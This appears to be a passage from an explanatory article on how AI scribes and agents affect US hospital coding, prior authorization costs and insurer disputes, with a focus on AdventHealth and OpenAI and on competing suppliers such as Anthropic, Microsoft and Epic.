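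The evidence linking the rise in complexity to AI is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. Wennberg and colleagues show that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they didn't compare hospitals with and without them. In September, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated the cost of AI-backed coding at about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The association represents insurers, which have a financial interest in lower payments.

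The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated. It attributes the trend partly to sicker patients and reports that a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. It also points out that insurers have done the same for their own benefit. A federal advisory commission found that upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than the evidence supports, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

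Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers privately accepted that scribes were raising coding intensity. The briefing also describes a UCSF study in which doctors with a scribe brought in roughly $3,000 more a year. At one health system in the Peterson report, the gain was $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year.

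The Peterson institute estimates that scribes save a physician about two hours a year, far less than the 22 minutes a day in the Wisconsin trial. If the true saving is close to two hours a year, a scribe's main benefit to a hospital is extra revenue, which insurers, employers and patients pay even when every diagnosis is correct.

AdventHealth's physician advisors are known to use ChatGPT to assess admissions, but OpenAI doesn't mention coding. The incentive is similar to the one in coding, because a tool that finds evidence of severe illness can support a better-paid admission status as well as a better-paid diagnosis. AdventHealth also uses ambient scribes, to which the coding evidence applies more directly.

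### Less paperwork or more?

Insurers have started to push back with their own automation. Digital Health Insights reports that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for doctors' visits by one payment level unless the records clearly supported the higher one. Hospitals and doctors then have to appeal to get the difference. Small practices may be hurt most, because they can lose income to these cuts without having had AI tools to raise it.

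Whether paperwork grows depends on how much AI lowers the cost of each exchange and how many more exchanges follow. The Peterson institute estimates that one prior authorization submission costs the provider $20–$30 and the insurer $40–$50. The example below uses the midpoints of those ranges, starts with 1,000 submissions, and assumes that AI cuts a user's cost per submission by 40% after software costs.

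| Situation | Submissions | Provider's cost | Insurer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 | $70,000 |
| Only the provider does, and submissions rise by half | 1,500 | $22,500 | $67,500 | $90,000 |
| Both do, and submissions rise by half | 1,500 | $22,500 | $40,500 | $63,000 |
| Both do, and submissions double | 2,000 | $30,000 | $54,000 | $84,000 |

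When the provider uses AI and the insurer doesn't, the provider's costs fall but their combined costs rise by $20,000. A hospital that tracks its staff's time per task, as AdventHealth does, would count this as a success. The insurer would then automate too, because its costs have risen. Once both use AI, they are better off only if submissions rise by less than two-thirds.

Nobody has published good data on which of these situations is closest to reality. Several participants at the Peterson institute's January 2026 workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply on both sides. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the review queue kept growing. These are anecdotes from an invited group. The institute also found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim after including the price of the software.

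The software would reduce paperwork more reliably if it settled coverage requests during the patient's visit. In a pilot with Cleveland Clinic, Optum Rx, which manages prescription benefits, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials due to missing information. Those are the company's own results for drug requests, which may be easier to settle than disputes over hospital stays.

Differences between insurers' rules limit how far this can go. Four large US insurers together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. A federal rule will require many insurers to offer a direct data link for these requests by January 2027. The link can deliver each insurer's rules faster but won't standardize them.

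### One supplier on both sides

OpenAI now works with companies on both sides of these disputes. Its November partners for computer-use agents include CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, and Cigna Healthcare. OpenAI lists authorization requests, referrals and discharge planning among the agents' tasks.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents are denying AdventHealth's claims. CVS also runs pharmacies and provides primary care, so it could use agents to both submit and receive requests. Aetna does have AI agents for claims. CVS Health (2026) announced a new version in May and reported that it cut processing time by more than 20%, but didn't present it as part of the work with OpenAI.

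A shared supplier could help if it led hospitals and insurers to exchange information in the same format, since missing or mismatched details cause many avoidable denials. It could also remove a useful check. If a hospital's model mistakes the time of an admission order for the start of treatment, a reviewer using the same model may make the same mistake.

OpenAI's commercial interest also differs from its customers'. A hospital and an insurer both gain if a dispute ends after one exchange, while a supplier that charges for use earns more if it takes five. Hospitals already pay for ChatGPT for Healthcare's advanced functions with credits. OpenAI has less to lose from long disputes than hospitals or insurers do, though there is no evidence that it designs its products to prolong them.

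### What OpenAI and its rivals gain

A named customer is valuable to OpenAI because hospitals are cautious buyers. AdventHealth's technical group asks how a proposed tool has performed elsewhere, and other hospitals presumably ask the same. OpenAI's sales staff can cite a story about a system with more than 50 hospitals, though without the underlying data it shows only that a large hospital system was willing to buy.

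Purinton told OpenAI that AdventHealth appreciated "being closer to the edge of what's possible" and found OpenAI highly collaborative. Early access and attention from a supplier's engineers can be very valuable to a customer, and they also give AdventHealth a reason to speak well of the product. Neither company has disclosed whether AdventHealth receives a discount.

Several companies compete with OpenAI for this work. Anthropic sells Claude for Healthcare, whose early adopters include Banner Health in Phoenix, according to Becker's Hospital Review. BHM Healthcare Solutions compared both companies' products and concluded that both target prior authorization. OpenAI offers hospitals templates for it, and Anthropic has described sample instructions that its model can use to review requests.

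Microsoft reaches hospitals through its DAX Copilot scribe, which Northwestern Medicine uses inside Epic. Epic also has its own AI tools and is probably in the strongest position for chart work, because hospitals already keep their records in its software. The Peterson institute notes that companies that supply records software also control most of the steps where providers look up a patient's coverage and match a request to the insurer's rules.

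OpenAI's advantage is breadth, because AdventHealth's doctors can use the same workspace as its finance, HR and IT staff, much of whose work doesn't involve Epic. Computer-use agents could also let OpenAI's tools work across programs that rival suppliers control.

These companies don't always compete directly. Abridge sells its own scribe and is also one of OpenAI's partners for the agents. HCA Healthcare, another of OpenAI's launch customers, had earlier worked with Google Cloud and the scribe company Augmedix. A hospital system that keeps several suppliers can compare them on the same cases and bargain over price, but it also has more contracts, security settings and updates to check.
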